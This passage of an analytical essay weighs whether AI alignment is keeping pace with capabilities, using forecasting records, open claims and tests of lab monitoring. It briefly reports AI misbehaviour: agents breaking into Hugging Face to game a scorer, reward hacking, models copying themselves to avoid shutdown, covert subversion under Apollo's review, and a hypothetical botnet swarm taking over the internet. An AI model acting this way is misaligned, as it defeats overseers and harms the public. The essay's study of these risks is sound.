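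Choosing the measure is the hardest step. Capability scores and alignment scores have no common unit, so comparing them can't show which is ahead. Testing a lab's monitoring against its newest model avoids this problem, because the monitoring will catch less if capabilities improve faster than it does. Evaluators already do similar work. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities.

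The number of planted cases matters too. If the evaluator plants 100 cases in each test and a lab's true catch rate stays at 80 per cent, the measured rate will still fall by 10 points or more about one time in twenty, just by chance. With 400 cases, a fall that large would almost never happen by chance. The two sides also have to agree in advance what to conclude if a lab refuses the test.

The final claim is much narrower than the original verdict. A speaker could be wrong about it and still believe that alignment is falling behind, since catching hidden misbehaviour is only part of the problem. The result should still shift listeners' views, provided the two sides gave it different odds. Suppose a pessimist gave the fall an 80 per cent chance and an optimist gave it 30. A fall would then favour the pessimist's view by a ratio of about 2.7, while no fall would favour the optimist's by 3.5.

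### Claims still open in December 2026

Few real claims are this precise. The oldest goal in the table below comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and OpenAI restated its target for an automated AI researcher in *Research acceleration* (2026). Amodei's goal for interpretability comes from his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the most recent entry is one of four claims that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is assessing at OpenAI.

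| Claim open on 4 December 2026 | Speaker and date | Due | Test | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | OpenAI, July 2023 | July 2027 | Convince the machine learning and safety community | How many people must be convinced |
| Interpretability can reliably detect most problems in models | Amodei, April 2025 | "By 2027" | None given | Most of how many problems; start or end of the year |
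| Build an automated AI researcher | OpenAI, restated September 2026 | March 2028 | OpenAI's own measurements, if it follows its earlier practice | Whether people still do the hard parts |
| An automated alignment researcher is "in sight" | Leike, January 2026 | No date | As good as people at alignment research, and trusted to do it | Almost everything |
| An AI swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | Amodei, September 2026 | March to September 2027 | None given | Whether the ability existed if nobody saw it used |
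| A swarm could try to overthrow a government | Christiano, November 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | An attempt | No latest date |
| OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Under assessment since November 2026 | About March 2027 | Apollo's findings | What OpenAI removes from the report |

OpenAI's four-year goal is easier to check than most because the company let outsiders judge whether it had been met, though it did not say how many of them it had to convince. A survey like the one AI Impacts runs could settle whether the goal was met if both sides agreed beforehand on a threshold, such as 70 per cent of respondents calling the problem solved.

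A goal isn't a forecast, however, and OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Leike told Wiblin that summer that the team had picked four years as a compromise, because it didn't know how much time it would have but wanted an ambitious deadline it could still meet. He also made a forecast that listeners can fairly hold him to, saying that the team's approach was "pretty likely going to work".

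The test has lost much of its value since OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024. If July 2027 passes without a solution, either the problem was harder than Leike thought or the company gave up. With its people and computing power intact, the team might have been twice as likely to miss the deadline if Leike was wrong about the difficulty as if he was right. Now OpenAI will almost certainly miss it in either case, so a miss would be little evidence that he was wrong. With 18 months to go, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the hard part remained unsolved.

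The March 2028 target has a firm date, but so far OpenAI has judged its own progress. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the easier goal of an automated research intern. Meeting the 2028 target also might not help alignment much. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 conversation with Filan, Leike divided the work into two kinds. One is ordinary machine learning, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected the industry to automate anyway. The other is deciding which experiments would make progress on alignment, and he saw automating that as his own team's job. A lab that automated only the first kind could announce an AI researcher while alignment fell further behind.

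Leike also told Filan that to get a lot of work out of an automated alignment researcher, you would want it to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks. His 2026 post gives no such threshold. If tasks take equal time and checking the AI's work takes none, people who hand over 99 per cent of their tasks can produce 100 times as much. By the same arithmetic, the Anthropic managers in Leike's informal poll valued their AI tools as if the tools did 10 to 25 per cent of the work. The tools have improved since, but the poll suggests that "in sight" could describe tools that are near the threshold or far from it.

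A lower threshold can also mislead. Claude has been able to pass the Anthropic alignment team's research brainstorming interview since version 3.7, but the team still needs its human researchers. Judging an automated researcher will also be hard because, as Leike told Filan, experts disagree about which directions in alignment are promising.

Amodei's warning about a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, is easy to misquote as a prediction. He wrote of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, and he thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. People will say he was right if this happens, but if it hasn't happened by the end of September 2027, he can still say that the ability existed and nobody used it, or that labs listened to him and improved their safeguards.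 Evaluators could test for the ability by releasing a swarm of the newest models, with their safeguards off, into a simulated network and measuring how much of it they seize and hold for a week.

His interpretability goal has a different weakness, because nobody can tell whether a method detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Researchers could plant flaws and count how many the method finds, an approach Leike described to Filan for testing human reviewers, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The deadline, "by 2027", is also ambiguous. If it means by the start of 2027, four weeks remained as of 4 December 2026.

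### Claims that nobody can check in time

MIRI claims that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. That claim will remain untested until somebody builds such a system, and if MIRI is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. If people do survive, that might not settle the argument, because MIRI could reply that the techniques had changed.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments in general can't be tested. They want a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not proof in the form of a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". The three have an obvious interest in winning the argument, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

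They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and then treated the surprise as compatible with their views. They compare the two men's suspicion of friendly models to suspecting that a colleague's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which nobody would believe without specific evidence.

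Part of the essay undercuts its own title. Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI models plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever see. They also argue that six kinds of misbehaviour the book's online appendix cites as signs of alien motives, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, look human instead. If those observations count against the theory, the theory does predict something. Their better complaint is that its defenders won't say in advance which results would count against it.

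One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader argued that if people can already work out how a model could fake good behaviour during training, that is enough reason to worry that a smarter model will do it. This is a good reason to listen to the argument, but listeners have to judge each step for themselves, with no result to check.

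A further reply is that a theory can only be tested against a rival. Suppose two engineers both expect the water behind a dam to keep rising for a week, but one thinks the dam will break and the other thinks it will hold. Each day's reading fits both views, so it would be unfair to call only the first view unfalsifiable. The same applies to Yudkowsky and an optimist who expects AI to become enormously powerful and turn out well. This defence wouldn't help an engineer who said the water might rise or fall, because any reading would fit his view.

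The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters to say in advance what an event would mean. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company, largely to learn how to trick a scorer. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of its task, among the most plausible future risks. Mechanize could count the break-in as the kind of ordinary problem it had described, and MIRI could count it as an early case of AI pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Neither had said beforehand how it would interpret such an event, so neither can claim much credit for predicting it.

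Both sides could still test their assumptions on weaker systems. MIRI thinks methods that work on weak systems fail on much stronger ones, while Mechanize thinks developers can keep finding and patching problems, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. An evaluator could take fixes that worked on one generation of models, apply them unchanged to the next two, and count how many of the old problems return. MIRI might say the serious failures will come later, but it could at least state how many failures it expects before then.

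"Alignment will be solved in time" has the same defect as MIRI's claim. "In time" means before superintelligence arrives, so until then an optimist can say that the solution isn't due yet. If superintelligence then kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the claim. Leike's claim that the problem looks solvable is even harder to refute, because a problem can go unsolved for a century and still be solvable.

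### How little near-term questions would settle

If people can't check the big claims, they might still find smaller ones that would bring their views closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

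The participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

| | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
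|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The participants had barely changed their views, and many said the project's arguments hadn't caused what little change there was. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's case well. One of the best cruxes (questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement) was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage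 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

An answer could even push the two sides further apart, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worried forecaster's estimate is 25 per cent, and she sees a 40 per cent chance that evaluators will find such a model by 2030. She would move to 34 per cent if they do and 19 per cent if they don't. A sceptic's estimate is 0.1 per cent, and he sees a 10 per cent chance of the same finding. He would move to 0.55 per cent if it happens and 0.05 per cent if it doesn't. If evaluators find the model, the gap widens from about 25 points to about 33, even though the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold. If they don't, the gap narrows to about 19 points.

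The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, so these results may exaggerate how stubborn experts are in general. Social ties probably also affect whether people change their minds. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which is reasonable if the peers have studied the evidence but circular if everyone is waiting for everyone else. One commenter thought the worried group had more to lose by conceding, since people in AI safety would have to accept that their work might not be among the most important in history.

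The cruxes were carefully worded but still left room for dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether one condition meant only that copies of a model could restart each other, or that the model could break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder.

Waiting for 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. The worried group's final median implied an 80 per cent chance of getting there without a catastrophe and the sceptics' implied 99.88 per cent, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25. A claim with a percentage and a date can look checkable even when hardly any outcome would count against it. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that estimates of existential risk, unlike most numerical forecasts, don't come from any validated model or method. One of its authors advises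 the same institute on another forecasting project, so the objection isn't to forecasting in general.

### Why outsiders can't verify what companies say about risk

Companies have the data to make much more precise claims, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't make them. She works at METR and was one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, though she writes for herself. She thinks companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. This is partly because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests.

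Much of the discussion after Amodei's September essay was about outside groups verifying companies' promises. Cotra thinks that before that, companies and outside investigators should produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival labs could then copy what works, and scientists who gain less from fast progress could help decide how much safety is enough. Readers could also tell tough evaluators from friendly ones, which partly answers Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope for jobs at the labs they inspect.

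More investigations would mean more work for METR, so she has a stake too. But publishing the evidence would also expose METR's mistakes, and she is open about its limits. The Hugging Face report had an appendix on methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code.

A published safety case would give readers something more definite to check. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes it as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm, a method that six British industries use. The structure helps outsiders because it divides "our model is safe" into smaller claims with evidence for each. If OpenAI had published one before July 2026, it might have included the claim that agents under test could not reach the internet. The incident would then have proved that claim false, and readers would have known which other conclusions depended on it.

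Embedded evaluators would mainly change who does the judging. Under the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, METR and two other assessors, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. It will examine four claims:

1. training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions;
2. strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out;
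3. models have not attempted it during internal use;
4. the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The third claim is the easiest to refute, since one clear counterexample in the records would be enough. The fourth is more like Amodei's botnet warning, because it is about what would happen in cases that may not have arisen yet.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms make a bad finding hard to hide, but readers could still be unable to check the reasoning behind a conclusion. Zvi welcomes the agreements and the choice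 of assessors, despite the limits on their access.

Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months, and in October 2026 METR reviewed sections of that August's report. The company also keeps a public roadmap of its safety plans. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the policy behind the reports and roadmap a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Checking in 2028 whether the company met its goals will require a dated copy of the version that set them.

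## What do the speakers' track records show?

Readers can now compare some past claims about AI with what happened. A speaker may have a record of forecasting capabilities, forecasting how alignment will go, or keeping promises. A verdict on pace depends heavily on forecasts about alignment, but these have the smallest record of the three. Nearly all the forecasts that anyone has been able to check are about capabilities.

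| Speaker | Capabilities | Alignment | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Two early failures, one bet won | Nothing resolved | None comparable |
| Christiano | One bet lost | Nothing resolved | None comparable |
| Kokotajlo | Two detailed scenarios, broadly right | One prediction, arguably wrong | None comparable |
| Leike | None found | One worry that faded, one forecast still open | None comparable |
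| Amodei and Anthropic | Forecast about AI-written code, missed on most counts | One goal still open | Withdrew a pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | Met a research goal by its own measurements | One goal still open | Reportedly failed to deliver promised computing power |
| Marcus and LeCun | One probable success, one clear miss | Nothing resolved | None comparable |

### Marking a forecast

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score. Each claim's outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The speaker's score is the average squared difference between these outcomes and the probabilities the speaker gave. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

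Suppose a speaker assigns a 90 per cent probability to each of ten claims, and six come true. Each true claim adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum of squared errors, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81.

Brier score = (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33

This speaker was right more often than not, but she scored worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. Her score was poor mostly because she was too confident. If she had said 60 per cent each time, she would have scored 0.24.

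The score requires probabilities and a complete list of the speaker's claims, and almost nobody who gives verdicts on alignment has supplied both. Without a complete list, whoever compiles the record can make it look good or bad by choosing which claims to include. For example, if a forecaster gets 80 of 100 claims right, a critic can publish only the 20 failures.

### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

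The best-known list of failures concerns Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), soon after the "Death With Dignity" post frightened many readers. Two of Garfinkel's examples are predictions that have clearly proved wrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humanity, probably around 2008 or 2010.

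In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with a deep insight and little computing power, whose AI would rewrite its own code and change the world almost at once. Frontier labs now need enormous data centres, so he seems to have been wrong about the computing power, but nobody yet knows whether he was right about how suddenly AI would change the world.

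The nanotechnology forecast is the most telling because it resembles his present view in that he was unusually sure a new technology would soon kill everyone. But he was about 20 at the time, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answers that the disavowal mostly concerns his failure to see how hard alignment would be and doesn't address his habit of overconfidence.

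Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky's record look better. He thought a one-sided list was fair because Yudkowsky's admirers already trusted him so much and Yudkowsky often pointed to his own successes. That may justify publishing the list, but readers can't use it to work out how often Yudkowsky is right. Hanson had misses too. Garfinkel notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to write out common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.

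One commenter objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, since people with no failures have usually made no bold claims. He accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident and wanted readers to lower Yudkowsky's probabilities but still take his general picture seriously. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without their probabilities deserving unusual weight.

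Both positions give readers a reason to study Yudkowsky's ideas and neither supports his near-certainty, so they are closer than the argument's tone suggests. Another commenter showed why the exact probability matters. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the probability is 50 per cent. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's figure would therefore abandon pandemic prevention that a worried but less certain funder would keep funding.

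### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky also has a clear success. In late 2021 he and Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano, who recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, so outsiders had to take more on trust. Christiano accepted that he had lost, according to a comment under his post.

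If we treat the two forecasts as exactly 8 and 16 per cent, Christiano's Brier score on this question is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71. Both scores are very poor, and Yudkowsky's is better only because he gave an AI win twice the probability. A listener who had trusted the two men equally might therefore now favour him by two to one. If no AI had won, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one.

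Even the ratio of 2 is probably too high. Christiano wrote beforehand that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had been more confident about the hardest problem. He gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving it, and in 2025 both systems failed to.

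Christiano also said in advance that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50. His alarm in 2026 is easier to trust because he had said years earlier what kind of evidence would shorten his timelines. But the bet was about mathematics, and Christiano wrote that the two men couldn't find a clean disagreement on the deeper questions that divided them.

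### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Kokotajlo has the most detailed record of anyone in the table. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, but lists some exceptions. He expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

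That praise comes from a co-author of Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, in an article announcing it. A less friendly judge might have found more mistakes. But Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 post before ChatGPT existed, and anyone can still read it and check its predictions for themselves.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The scenario isn't quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they had accepted that making the scenario more specific made it less likely to be right. A story with 15 independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has less than a 4 per cent chance of being right about all of them. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers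 was 2030.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario and found that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
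| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The worst of these misses is larger than it looks, because models were already scoring 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified when the scenario appeared, so they gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. The authors also found an error in their published graph of how fast AI would take on longer coding tasks. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model that should have produced the graph. The lower number seems fairer, because readers had only seen the graph.

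By August 2026 the estimate had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace and uses 75 as its main figure. Some of this rise may have come from the authors dropping their old benchmark and computing predictions from the calculation. That removed the poor SWE-bench result, but also some computing predictions that had been mostly on pace. They admit other misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey they had chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase.

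The 75 per cent figure measures speed, not accuracy. The scenario gave no probabilities for most of its details, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also graded their own predictions, although they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet. The record is still good evidence that Kokotajlo understands how fast capabilities are growing. He also lengthened his timelines during 2025 and shortened them slightly in 2026, as one would expect from someone following the evidence. The dates for the scenario's most dramatic events have not yet arrived.

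### Amodei and the code

In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The deadline for the 90 per cent prediction was September 2025, and whether it came true depends on whose code one counts.

He was almost certainly wrong about the software industry as a whole. About a month after he spoke, the heads of Google and Microsoft put the share at their companies at around 30 per cent, and those companies use AI more than most. There is no sign that either came near 90 per cent by September.

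In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Yet Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. If the share had been above 90 per cent, Anthropic would presumably have said so. Both claims could be right if Amodei was counting everything that AI wrote, including throwaway scripts, while the later figure covers only code that engineers accepted into Anthropic's products and systems. In that case, the forecast came true only at Anthropic and a few partners, and only by the broader count.

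He was right about the direction, since the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about many things, credited him in 2021 with an earlier success, predicting that simply making neural networks larger would produce models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The coding forecast failed because he expected the rest of the world to change as quickly as his own company. He also sells the product that he said would write the code. A listener could reasonably trust him about what the newest models can do and add time to any date he gives for their effects outside his company. His September 2026 worry about a botnet is partly a claim about what the newest models can do, so the failed forecast is weaker evidence against it than against his dates for those wider effects.

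### Sceptics on the same terms

Sceptics have also made predictions with deadlines. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. He drew up the list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a separate bet that runs to the end of 2027. The tasks include producing a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy discovery. No AI had done any of these three by the end of 2025, so Marcus would have been wrong only if one system had managed at least five of the other seven. He was probably right, though he had chosen a safe threshold.

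Several enthusiasts did worse in the same collection. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction rated mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the six open Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. None did, so his Brier score on that claim was 0.36.

Marcus's broader claims have held up less well. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. AI models then improved on several tests faster than most forecasters expected, though he can still defend the title because it includes no date or measure.

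LeCun made a claim that was easier to refute when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even "GPT-5000" wouldn't, because no text explains it. Language models were answering that question correctly by the following year. He had offered it as an example of something they could not learn, though he could reply that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding. His larger claim, that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, is still open.

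If someone has been wrong about what AI can't do, listeners have a reason to discount his reassurance that it can't become dangerous, but his mistake is much weaker evidence about whether alignment research is keeping up. LeCun mostly doubts that the dangerous systems will be language models, and he could be right about that even though he was wrong about the table.

### Forecasts about alignment

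Hardly anyone has a track record on alignment. *AI 2027* contains one of the few predictions whose date has passed. It predicted that by late 2025, AI models in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. The scenario's authors list this as a possible counterexample but can't decide how far it counts, because their prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked and partly not.

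Leike's 2025 memo is another partial case. His worry faded, but he didn't publish the memo or say what probability he had given. Neither his 2023 forecast about his OpenAI team's approach nor the probabilities Hubinger gave in early 2024 can be scored yet.

A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that people can rigorously grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. This makes the record lopsided, because a disaster could prove an optimist wrong tomorrow, but a year without one would hardly count against a pessimist. Until people publish forecasts of the results of tests with planted misbehaviour, a speaker's seemingly strong record on alignment probably comes from predictions about other things.

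### Promises

A company has some control over whether it keeps its promises, so they are easier to understand than its forecasts. When OpenAI launched Leike's team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20 per cent. Leike said when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

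OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter, and the promise was vague about how to calculate the share. The promise was also smaller than many people who heard "20 per cent" probably imagined, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not everything it would later own. If OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its total every year, the promised 20 units would be less than 1 per cent of its 2,700 units by July 2026.

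OpenAI's later goals are about what its AI can do. In October 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. It announced success on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defines the intern as able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

OpenAI met its date and deserves some credit for naming one, but it measured its own success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days. Many people would accept that much independence from an intern, but a sceptic could say that OpenAI hadn't met its own definition.

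Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its safety policy until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

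Removing the pledge openly was more honest than quietly ignoring it, and it gave the public a chance to object. But listeners had used the pledge as evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic removed it because of that pressure. If a company can cancel a promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage, the promise is little evidence of what the company will do.

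Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model, though no published rule required it to. Someone who judged the company only by its written commitments, or who thought dropping the pledge showed it had stopped caring about safety, would have predicted the delay poorly.

Both companies have only partly kept their September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Anthropic's promise to publish regular risk reports is easier to check, because the last report came out in August and the next is due by the end of February 2027. Promises like this one, with a short deadline and a visible result, will build a useful record faster than promises about computing budgets that outsiders can't see.

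### Does accuracy carry over?

Kokotajlo's accuracy about capabilities would be much more useful if it were also a sign that his views on alignment are more reliable. The best evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run judgement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and most of the rest specialists in AI or in other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

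*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary of the tournament, gives the probabilities each group of forecasters assigned to advances that AI later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
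| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results probably favour the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but all four depended largely on how fast language models improved.

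The specialists' advantage may not come from understanding AI better. Specialists on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

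The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about the risks than the least accurate quarter. So a listener can't use accuracy on questions about 2024 to judge whether the pessimists or the optimists are right about 2100.

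Even if the analysis included all 169 participants, it would often miss a true correlation of 0.1, because chance alone can produce values up to about 0.15. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Many of the others were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simply predicting no change beat the typical participant. Accuracy on such questions may mostly measure a willingness to expect little change, which is a poor test of judgement about AI. None of the results directly tested forecasts about alignment.

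Other evidence suggests that short-run forecasts are related to timelines, but not that either is related to alignment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Forecasts for that year were generally too high, the opposite of the mistake in the tournament. But Epoch AI warns that two people can agree about future scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland and the founders of Mechanize differ in this way, so even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not show which of them was right about the date of human-level AI.

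*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because forecasters can't practise on the arrival of human-level AI. But it describes extending what works on short-term questions to distant ones as an open problem. Alignment is harder still to forecast, because even someone who knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2028 would have to guess whether anyone will be able to control it.

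Goldman was right that track records can be excellent evidence, but his example was an astronomer who earned trust by predicting eclipses and then predicted another one. Skill at forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over as well to judging alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who forecast capabilities well are right about alignment 55 per cent of the time, while everyone else is right half the time. If one of these forecasters says that alignment is behind, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and a listener who was already 70 per cent sure of it should become 74 per cent sure. The forecasters' true advantage could be larger, but no study has yet measured it.

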